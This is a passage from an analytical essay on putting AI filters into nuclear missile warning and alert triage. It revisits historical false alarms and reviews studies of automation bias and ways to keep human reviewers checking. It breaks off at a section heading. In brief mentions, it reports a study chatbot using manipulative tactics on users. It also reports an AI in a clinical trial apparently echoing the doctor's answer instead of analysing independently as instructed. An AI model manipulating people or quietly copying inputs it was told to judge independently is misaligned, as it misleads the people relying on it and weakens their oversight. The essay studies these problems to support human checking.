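The officers of 1979 and 1980 caught false alarms by checking computer displays against direct reports from sensors, and armed forces now want AI to do more of that checking. Engineers replayed the Guam crash with the suppressed warning switched back on, but nobody has published a similar replay of the nuclear alarms. Any account of what an AI filter would have done with them therefore relies on reasoning rather than test results. Whether the filter would have stopped or strengthened the alarms depends on what data it received and where in the system it sat.

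### What governments want and what they promise

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for AI that would combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence into one picture of missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system should produce "confidence-scored alerts" and show results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst who makes the decision, to someone who only supervises, or straight into automated command systems.

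That project covers missile threats in general. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that the use of AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for tasks such as sensing and command "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants AI to preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, called in 2024 for "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*.

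The pledges of human control differ in whether they cover warnings. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Software could still determine what the people making that decision see. France and the United Kingdom promise human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. A missile warning informs such a decision, so a filter that closed one before anyone saw it might break the French and British pledge, but not the Chinese and American one.

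Both texts appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It warns of hallucinations, automation bias and less time to respond. The UN recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from Singapore, notes that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

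Those votes are weak evidence that governments want machines to decide, since Britain and France had already promised much of what the resolution demands. When the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI, it objected to "a global governance regime" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The two sides were no closer a year later. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons held a conference and called for human control of all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted it (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

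Whether people control a system is also a separate matter from how well it resists false alarms. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the Soviet system known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. If it detected an explosion and the link to the leadership was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. In June 1980, people were in charge at every step, yet SAC sent its crews to their bombers in response to a false alarm.

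Schwartz and Horowitz also found a reason governments might automate more than they promise. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied Russia's nuclear threat. Some but not all of their results suggest that people find a threat more credible when a machine will carry it out.

### More time, or errors nobody can see

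Supporters of AI in missile warning expect fewer false alarms and more time to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green among those who think AI could be stabilising, for example by making warning earlier and more accurate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

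Agahi considers that last use especially valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But the four best-known alarms came from test data, a faulty chip in a communications device, sunlight that the software misread, and a letter that went astray, rather than from broken sensors.

The argument about time is stronger, though the record of 3 June 1980 shows its limits. NORAD gave its formal "no" 29 minutes after the first false display, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Software that gave a reliable answer in five seconds would have left nearly all of that time for deciding what to do. But NORAD had reported after three minutes that no sensor had detected anything. Procedure caused most of the delay, so a faster answer would have saved little time unless the procedure let people act on it.

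Critics disagree about the main danger. Schwartz and Horowitz name Chyba, Johnson and Futter among those who think these technologies are destabilising, for instance because machines could escalate a conflict before people can step in. Klare reports that experts fear false or corrupted data will "poison" nuclear decisions. Agahi worries that AI can detect a launch without understanding the political situation that would show whether it is an attack.

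Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of complex systems, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that nobody can show in advance that AI is reliable enough for nuclear command. She credits the harmless endings of past false alarms mostly to "very conservative" engineering, which gives the people who doubted the alarms less credit than the erosion argument does. Her explanation fits the direct sensor feeds that engineers had provided by 1979, but not NORAD's habit of testing its lines with messages in the format of a real attack warning. AI has become far more capable since 2019, but nobody can yet prove in advance that it will be reliable in events that have never happened.

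### Three places for a filter

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three kinds of system as one. A classifier labels the signals from one source as a missile or something else. A comparer checks whether independent sensors report the same event. A summariser turns all the reports into an account of the situation for a commander. Northrop Grumman's software is a classifier, while the system the Defense Innovation Unit wants would do all three jobs.

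A summariser has already helped to cause one dangerous false alarm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the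 operation.

The episode described in Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) shows how a summary can remove the signs that might make a reader doubt it. Officials caught the error much as the officers of 1979 caught theirs, by going back to the original evidence, though they probably had longer because a ship moves far more slowly than a missile. Biddle writes that the episode could have led to human extinction, which goes well beyond what CNN's four anonymous sources described, since boarding a ship is several steps short of nuclear war.

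The table gives the likeliest result of putting each kind of filter in the path of each alarm.

| Alarm | Classifier | Comparer | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, test data | Endorses it, if reading the processed feed | Rejects it | Probably endorses it |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Rejects it, if at the receiving end | Rejects it | Could go either way |
| 1983, sunlight on clouds | Endorsed it at the time; a newer one might not | Depends on which account is right | Probably endorses it |
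| 1995, research rocket | Correctly reports a rocket | Confirms the rocket | Rejects it, if it has Norway's letter |

### The test data of November 1979

The simulated attack entered the system downstream of the sensors. A classifier reading a satellite's own signal would have had nothing to classify, so it would have neither stopped nor strengthened the alarm. A classifier reading NORAD's processed feed would have received data showing more than 200 missiles, in a pattern that people had designed to look like an all-out attack, and would probably have given it a high score.

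A comparer would have rejected the attack because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. A sensor's silence multiplies the odds of a real attack by

$$\frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{no attack})}$$

If working satellites would miss a mass attack one time in a hundred, as in the earlier calculation, the odds of a real attack fall to about a hundredth of what they were. This assumes that the comparer gets its sensor data from upstream of where the test data entered. If an exercise fed matching false reports into every sensor's line, the comparer would find that they agreed and wrongly confirm the attack.

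An AI filter would have helped only modestly, because the conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. A filter that answered within five seconds might have kept ten fighters and the President's command plane on the ground.

A summariser given only the processed feed would have written a clear account of an attack that was not happening. If it had also received the sensors' reports, it might have mentioned that they showed no launches. That fact should have come first, but software that weighs the number of reports could easily have put it last.

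### June 1980 and the screen nobody can explain

The faulty chip corrupted NORAD's warnings after the analysis was complete, so even a perfect filter at NORAD could not have stopped this alarm. Only a filter at SAC, the Pentagon or the alternate centre could have helped.

A classifier there would probably have rejected the numbers. On SAC's screen they jumped from 2 missiles to 200 in 18 seconds, vanished, and came back as 2,020 missiles of a different type. An engineer who knew how the chip failed could have written a more specific test for numbers made up only of 0s and 2s. Only 15 of the numbers from 1 to 9,999 fit that pattern, so a real attack would rarely produce several in a row. But that test would have let through the 9,000 missiles of 28 May and the 6 on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June. Stopping those alarms too would have required a filter that rejects implausible attacks in general,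 which NORAD's software trap did not do.

A comparer would also have rejected the reported attack if its sensor data did not pass through the faulty chip. SAC had no direct data from the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles, so a comparer there would have had one independent check on the 2,020 missiles instead of two.

A summariser might have made the alarm more convincing. Officers doubted the screens partly because the numbers made no sense. Software that had to give a single best estimate could have turned the same numbers into a report that about 2,000 intercontinental missiles and 200 submarine-launched ones were on their way, which would have resembled a plausible attack. This assumes the software removes contradictions. Designers could require it to report them, although a short summary leaves little room for that.

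In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig asks readers to imagine a similar case in which the officer at SAC sees a sophisticated AI algorithm's assessment of the whole situation instead of a numeric display. He has doubts and calls NORAD, the centre above his. In 1980 such a call could settle the matter, but here it may not, because nobody at NORAD really knows how the assessment is generated. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. If officers gave so much weight to random numbers that their own sensors contradicted, they would presumably give more to a polished assessment.

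But the comparison with 1980 also weakens his argument. NORAD could not explain what SAC's screen showed then either, but it recognised the attack as false because the sensors had detected nothing. It could check an AI's assessment against the sensors in the same way, without knowing what produced it.

Opacity becomes dangerous when software infers an attack that no single sensor shows. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software to make this kind of inference by finding patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". If a program predicted an imminent launch from faint signs in hundreds of sources, an officer could not refute it by pointing out that satellites had detected nothing. He would have to find another explanation for the signs or accept the prediction.

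Podvig would have liked the officers' checklist to include an option such as "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this". But he suspects that AI differs from older technology only in degree, and that the design of the network and the assumptions behind it matter more. The faulty chip supports his point about design, because the fault occurred after the analysis stage and better analysis would not have affected it.

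### Sunlight in 1983

Oko's software, itself a classifier, made the original mistake in 1983. A newer classifier might have done better if the satellite could track the light precisely enough. Software like Northrop Grumman's analyzes how an object moves, and a bright patch of cloud does not climb and accelerate as a missile does.

It also assumes suitable training data. The misleading alignment of sun, cloud and satellite was possible near the equinox, and this was Oko's first autumn in service. Unless engineers had kept recordings from the earlier satellites, a model might never have been trained on a reflection like this one. Models can give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, as Canale's detector did for programs made with tools absent from its training. Engineers who knew about the alignment could have calculated when it would occur and lowered the rating for those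 hours without AI.

Whether the comparer would have rejected the alarm depends on which account of that night is right. If the telescope images were clear and showed no missiles, it would have rejected the alarm. Chatham House, however, reports that weather ruled out a visual check and that other Oko satellites gave matching readings. If so, a comparer that treated the satellites as independent would have strengthened the alarm, and Petrov would have had to dismiss a warning that several satellites had confirmed. The satellites shared a design and software, so their agreement should have counted for much less than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

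The silence of ground radar in the first minutes was not evidence for or against an attack, because real missiles would still have been below the radar's horizon. The ratio in the formula is therefore 1, and the odds do not change. A crude program that compared sensors and counted every silent one as evidence against an attack would have reached the right conclusion in 1983 through faulty reasoning. In a real attack, it would also have counted radar silence as evidence against the attack until the missiles rose over the horizon.

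A summariser would have received the word "launch" and the highest reliability rating. Petrov also knew how new the system was and had spent weeks debugging it. Software could have taken that into account only if someone had given it the maintenance records. A present-day language model would probably also flag five missiles as oddly few for a first strike, but it may well have learned this from articles about Petrov, so the events of 1983 would be a poor test of its judgment.

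### The missing letter of 1995

The Russian radar detected a real rocket in 1995, so even a perfect classifier would have reported one. If the software had not been trained on the Black Brant XII and had to match it to the closest known type, it would probably have labeled it a Trident. The label "unknown missile" would have been more accurate but little more reassuring.

Comparing sensors reveals when one of them is wrong, but here the radar had correctly detected a rocket. A second radar would have confirmed the detection, and the satellites could not have identified the rocket.

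Of the three filters, only the summariser could have supplied the missing fact. With access to Norway's letter, software could have matched its details to the radar track within seconds. If a mistake at the Russian foreign ministry kept the letter from the radar crews, a program with access to the ministry's files might have found it, but no program could have found a letter lost in the mail.

This is the best case in the record for letting AI combine intelligence with sensor data, although a shared list of announced launches would have worked as well. If a notice were enough to close an alert, however, an attacker could announce a research rocket and launch a missile instead. The software would have to keep checking the flight path against the notice until the rocket came down.

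### "Nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles"

Podvig ends his account of June 1980 with Petrov's argument that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Podvig writes that an operator who cannot reach that conclusion "won't really help you". A programmer could easily turn the argument into a rule that dismisses any attack of five missiles or fewer.

The rule would have correctly dismissed the 1983 alarm, the single rocket of 1995 and the single missile that a radar reported off Oregon in October 1979. But it would have passed the November 1979 alarm, which showed more than 200 missiles. On 3 June 1980 it would have suppressed the first two missiles reported to SAC, then passed a report of 200 missiles 18 seconds later. So it would have stopped the small false alarms but not the ones that put fighters in the air or sent bomber crews to start their engines.

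Some real attacks would be small. A crew might launch without authority, a country such as North Korea might have few missiles to fire, or an attacker might use one warhead to blind radars before a larger strike, as the Russian technicians feared in 1995. Even a huge attack can look small at first, because the sensors may not detect every launch at once. Petrov's screen first showed one missile, and the count then rose to five.

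The earlier calculation assumed that 5% of real attacks and half of all false alarms would begin with so few missiles, so a filter using the rule would remove half of the false alarms and miss 5% of real attacks. An enemy who learned of the rule could raise the miss rate to 100% by starting with five missiles. An enemy could not have exploited Petrov's reasoning this way, because he used it once and nobody knew in advance that he would.

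Whether the rule is reasonable also depends on the decision it informs. Five missiles would leave most of a large arsenal intact, so leaders deciding whether to retaliate lose little by waiting to see if the missiles are real. Missile defence operators cannot wait, because they have to fire interceptors before the warheads arrive. Senior American officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the missile defence the United States is building, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. If the same software served both retaliation and missile defence, a rule that reduced the risk of retaliating against a false alarm could leave a city undefended.

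### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

The lack of training data is a bigger problem for some filters than for others, depending on their job. A classifier can learn what a rising missile looks like from test flights, space launches and missiles fired in recent wars. A comparer also needs data on how several sensors behave together during a mass nuclear attack, when the enemy may be jamming or destroying them, and nobody has observed such an attack. A summariser that judges whether the country is under nuclear attack has no real positive examples to learn from.

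Designers can fill the gap with simulations, but this recreates the problem of November 1979. A filter trained on simulated attacks that catches 99% of them in testing will also mistake about 99% of similar simulations for real attacks if they leak into the live system. Making the simulations more realistic does not help, because a leaked one then resembles a real attack more closely. If the resemblance were perfect, the filter's *d′* between the two would be zero, whatever its threshold. It could tell them apart only with evidence from outside the feed, such as satellites that detect no launch or a label marking the data as a test. Labels are less dependable than satellites, as the wrongly set switch in Australia showed in March 1980.

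Confidence scores have a related weakness. Take a filter that trained on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, and that is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence on such a mixture. In use, real attacks are far rarer, and the odds become

$$\text{odds after the alert} = \text{odds before it} \times \frac{0.99}{0.01}$$

An alert marked 99% has about a 0.1% chance of being real on a calm day, when the prior chance is 1 in 100,000, but the same alert has a 50% chance in a crisis, when the prior chance is 1%. A designer could correct the score for the prior chance, but nobody knows what it is, and it changes with the political situation, which Agahi thinks AI may fail to understand.

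New equipment also makes old data less useful. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired its last two 1970s-era warning satellites as it prepares to field a new system. A filter trained on recordings from the old satellites may misclassify data from the new ones, just as Google's breast-screening system recalled more women when their images came from a newer machine.

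A filter that works well can still damage the checks around it. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed even though every part did what its designers specified. Its legs produced a normal jolt of noise as they unfolded, and the software, which was programmed to treat such a signal as touchdown, shut off the engines.

Missile warning could fail in the same way. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised a fault when the processed display disagreed with the direct sensor data. If an AI filter removed doubtful tracks from the processed display but not from the direct feeds, the two might disagree many times a day for harmless reasons, and officers would learn to discount the disagreement. If designers filtered both, the two would agree even when the filter was wrong.

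## Ways to keep people checking, and how well they work

If people check less once software has checked first, designers can make checking a fixed part of the job. Productive friction is a deliberate step that takes time or effort and helps people detect errors. A 30-second wait before each alert opens helps only if people spend it thinking about the case, and it adds up to more than four hours a day for an analyst with 500 alerts. A second signature adds no scrutiny if the second person signs whatever the first one did. A warning box that people dismiss by reflex adds a click and catches nothing. All three would pass an audit that counted completed steps. To find out whether a step is productive, a hospital or security centre has to compare the errors people catch with and without it.

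In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of having to earn AI help from the effect of waiting for it. They had 398 people write a short essay, some with a chatbot that would draft text from the start. For another group, the chatbot only coached until the writer's own draft contained a position and a supporting argument, and then it would draft text too. A third group got the drafting feature after the same delays as the second group, regardless of what they had written. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages, half of them flawed, without AI help. People who had to earn access judged the passages faster than those who had only waited, but identified errors about equally well. The researchers recruited the waiting group later, so assignment to it was not random.

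### Committing to an answer first

People who record their own judgment before seeing the machine's can compare the two. The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was wrong on a quarter of the meals, offered suggestions with explanations. Some people saw these immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

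| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered just under half of the accuracy people lost when they saw wrong advice. It barely changed the overall score, which implies that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from 72% to about 67%. If following good advice counts as a hit and following bad advice as a false alarm, *d′* rises from about 0.2 to 0.5. So forcing made people more reluctant to accept advice in general and somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, though they were still poor at it.

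The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. Waiting half a minute worked about as well as committing to an answer, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between friction and delay. People may have used the wait to work out their own answer because they had nothing else to look at, whereas an analyst with a full queue would probably spend it on another alert.

In a newer trial, doctors did no better when they assessed cases before consulting an AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to use a customised GPT-4 before or after making their own assessment of difficult cases. Those who used the AI first scored 85% and those who used it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Using the AI second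 also took 57 seconds longer per case, although that difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

This conflicts with the meal experiment less than it seems to. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their average score. The trial did not separately measure how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes, which is what matters for a rare false alarm.

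It did reveal a fault in the procedure. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI was apparently copying the doctor. A security centre that wants independent judgments from an analyst and an AI must therefore hide each one's answer from the other until both have finished, because an instruction to ignore the first answer is not enough.

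Prompting people with more questions about an AI's output does not reliably make them less likely to overrely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to question the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although participants thought it was more helpful. Combining the two questions may have been worse than asking only one.

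In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a chatbot used manipulative tactics on people planning a trip and a work presentation. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of its suggestions. A plain on-screen warning cut that to 53.7%, but the same warning with a compulsory written reply had no detectable benefit over no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect from the reply. Still, the results suggest that a safeguard can work without being burdensome. The plain warning appeared at the moment of the decision and left people's attention free for the message itself.

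### Showing the evidence beside the verdict

In 1979, officers could compare the attack shown by the computer with reports straight from the sensors. The obvious modern equivalent is to show the source data next to the AI's verdict so that people can check it quickly, though it matters a great deal who chooses the data.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 736 questions in total, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

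The physicians also rated whether the citations supported the AI's answer. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These are small numbers, and a doctor who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have been more likely to think the citations supported it. Even so, a citation does not work as a check if it persuades people of whatever answer it accompanies.

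How much should a supporting citation have persuaded them? On 192 questions, three physicians each rated the citations, and the published percentages imply that a majority saw support for 143 of the AI's 168 correct answers and for 11 of its 24 wrong ones. The odds that a supported answer was right therefore rise by a factor of

$$\frac{143/168}{11/24} \approx 1.9$$

which is modest. An answer with no supporting citation was more informative, since its odds of being right fell to little more than a quarter of what they had been. The reason is probably that the AI had picked the citations itself. If it has misunderstood a case, it can find a real textbook passage about the wrong disease, and the passage will fit the wrong answer perfectly well. A missile officer's direct sensor feed has no such connection to the computer's conclusion.

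Showing people the separate conclusions behind an AI's verdict has a similar weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a photograph and a list of specifications. Some saw only the combined verdict, and others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. Seeing the separate conclusions made people follow the AI more when the two agreed, whether the AI was right or wrong, and made no difference when they disagreed.

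The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so ignoring the disagreement did no harm in this experiment. Outside the laboratory, agreement between independent sources is usually good evidence. But the car buyers treated agreement as proof and made no use of conflict. That should worry designers, because conflict is what made officers suspicious in June 1980, when different command posts were seeing different attacks. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

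Explanations help most when people can verify them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. People relied on wrong suggestions less when they were given partial explanations, meant to make them work out the rest, than when they were given none, and they relied on them least when given full explanations. Anyone can check the length of a path or a spelling, but an explanation of why a login looks malicious is much harder to test, and people may take it as a sign that the system is competent. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites work by Steyvers and others in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

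### Uncertainty and contrary evidence

In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than people who saw only the explanation. A confidence figure should show people which verdicts to check, but it gives them no information to check them with. It can also mislead people about rare events, as in the earlier example of the alert marked 99%.

Software can instead withhold its verdict when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. They made three decisions alone and six with an AI that either showed every prediction or withheld some. Withholding reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but increased false negatives, cases in which clinicians missed a condition the patient had. Clinicians may have taken a missing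 prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, just as an analyst might assume there is no threat because a filter raised no alert. A display that reads "not assessed, please examine" might prevent some of these errors, but it would need testing.

An easier method is to have the system report what it observed instead of telling people what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or police to mental health emergencies. When a biased AI worded its advice as a recommendation, both groups chose police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions. This suggests that a triage system should display "login from a new country" rather than "malicious: isolate this computer".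 However, people would presumably make less use of good recommendations too.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even forcing designs explain only the machine's own decision, and proposes building support around hypotheses instead. An analyst who suspects that a scheduled backup triggered an alert could then ask for the evidence for and against that explanation. Petrov reasoned in much the same way about the five missiles his system reported. This approach would take longer than reading a verdict, and it works only if the software supplies contrary evidence as readily as supporting evidence.

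### Fake threats in real luggage

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require it and that it also identifies screeners who detect too few threats. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

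The fakes counter the prevalence effect by making threats more common. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports experiments in which people watched simulated security cameras. Those who saw only two threats in two hours missed about 45% of them, and repetition lowered the error rate. These results support the mechanism but don't prove that the fakes help screeners find more real bombs. Airports find so few real bombs that a direct test would be nearly impossible.

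Projection also produces a count of misses, which most alert systems lack. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study that used projection data to follow screeners through their shifts. When workload was high, the share of threats they detected fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. However, scoring individual screeners accurately takes a lot of data. A screener who finds 80 of 100 fakes could have a true detection rate from about 71% to 87%.

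The score measures detection only of threats in the image library, so a screener may be excellent at spotting the stored guns and still miss a new kind of bomb, much as Canale's system missed most new types of attack. About one projected image in six also looks wrong because the threat does not sit naturally among the other objects. These flaws seem to affect detection only slightly, but a screener could learn to look for them instead of the threat.

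A security centre could insert fake attacks into its alert queue in the same way, but someone might act on one. At an airport, the software can reveal the fake as soon as the screener responds, before anyone searches a passenger, so it stays on one screen. In November 1979, a test scenario reached several command posts at once, and fighter jets took off. Anyone who inserts test data needs a separate system to generate it, a barrier that keeps it off other screens, and an automatic reveal before anyone acts.

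Alertness is harder to test in missile warning. Advance notice of tests helped NORAD's users recognise stray data in March 1980, but a test that everyone expects cannot measure whether they are alert. If tests came unannounced and far outnumbered real warnings, officers could reasonably suspect that any attack on their screens was another test. A baggage screener can treat every gun as real because stopping a bag takes only a few seconds. Treating every missile warning as real would be intolerable in a nuclear command post, so exercises there belong in a simulator.

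### Reviewing what the filter discarded

A filter hides its misses, but people can look for them by examining a random sample of the alerts it suppressed. If a share *p* of suppressed alerts is real, the chance of finding at least one real alert among *n* is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. At five minutes per alert, the review would take 250 hours, more than six weeks' work for one analyst.

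The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every real alert they see, but someone who has just dismissed 900 false ones may not. If reviewers recognise only 60% of real alerts, they need a sample of about 5,000 for the same 95% chance. Adding some known attacks to the sample would show how many they miss. Mixing the suppressed alerts, unmarked, into the ordinary queue would also stop reviewers from assuming that the filter was right.

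Finding a real alert among those the filter dismissed shows that it misses some, but is weak evidence of how often. If one in 1,000 dismissed alerts is real, a sample of 3,000 will contain three on average. If the filter got worse and that rate doubled, the average would rise to six, but there would still be about a 15% chance of finding three or fewer. A manager would need a larger sample, or several months of results, to see the change.

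Random review stops working for events that almost never occur. If one suppressed alert in ten million is real, reviewers would need to sample about 30 million to be likely to find one. A reviewer could have checked all 3,703 routine American missile conferences without finding an attack, because there had been none. Sampling more heavily from the alerts to which the filter assigned the lowest confidence reduces the number people must review, but it may miss a real alert that the filter suppressed with high confidence.

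Reviewing suppressed alarms can expose a bad rule before it causes harm. If the Guam system had recorded the alarms it suppressed, a reviewer with a map could have noticed the pattern within a week, even if none of those alarms were real. So reviewers should look for patterns in what the filter removes as well as for individual misses.

### Practising without the system

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted work on the same task, to limit fatigue and the habit of deferring to the machine. Analysts would then see some of the raw alerts that a filter removes. But the Polish colonoscopy centres already alternated similarly, and their doctors' unaided detection still fell. Even if AI didn't cause the decline, it is a reason to doubt that alternating is enough, especially if people treat the unassisted days as an interruption.

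Working without a good system also has drawbacks. Based on the MASAI trial's figures, a clinic that switched the AI off one day in ten would find about 7 fewer of every 1,000 known cancers at screening. A security team that turned off its alert filter for a day might be left with thousands of alerts that nobody could examine.

Stored cases avoid this drawback, and because the answers are known, people can learn from their mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors practise on simulations in which the AI is wrong by design, and make their own assessment before they see its advice. That is more promising than a lecture on automation bias, since Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and followed it anyway. Stored cases cannot reproduce the boredom of a real night shift when the AI has been right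 for months.

### Dislike, unequal benefits and routine

People often resent the extra work. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people tried six kinds of friction while writing. Friction consistently increased their workload and writing time, though it also made the text feel more like their own. *Drag or Traction* (2026) describes a designer who rejected friction outright and, when nothing slowed the process, pasted AI output word for word. If such steps are optional, the people who most need them may be the first to turn them off.

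The benefits of forcing may also go mostly to people who already like to think hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong in Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing raised fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among people low in it, though the second rise could be due to chance. But both groups gained about equally on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove. In a study of loan decisions, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait. This evidence is too mixed to justify using a personality test to decide who needs help with checking.

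Even a step that works at first can become routine. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review computer code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The paper favours habituation over justified trust as the explanation, arguing that a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is unconvincing, because a reviewer with good reason for trust would be expected to inspect less. The researchers would need to know how many faults the reviewers let through to tell the two explanations apart.

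*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. These records are easy to collect and could help a manager notice that staff are checking less carefully. But staff who know their review times are recorded can leave a review open without reading it, so a test with a few planted errors would be harder to cheat.

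## Whether an AI system should preserve friction

Deliberate friction takes time, and people often resent it or learn to click through it, so designers need a good reason to build it into an AI system. The usual reason is that a person still answers for the decision. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A person remains responsible for the decision.
2. Someone responsible for a decision must be able to detect the system's errors.
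3. Detecting them takes evidence and practice.
4. Triage removes both unless designers prevent it.

Therefore the system should supply them.

### Who is responsible, and for what

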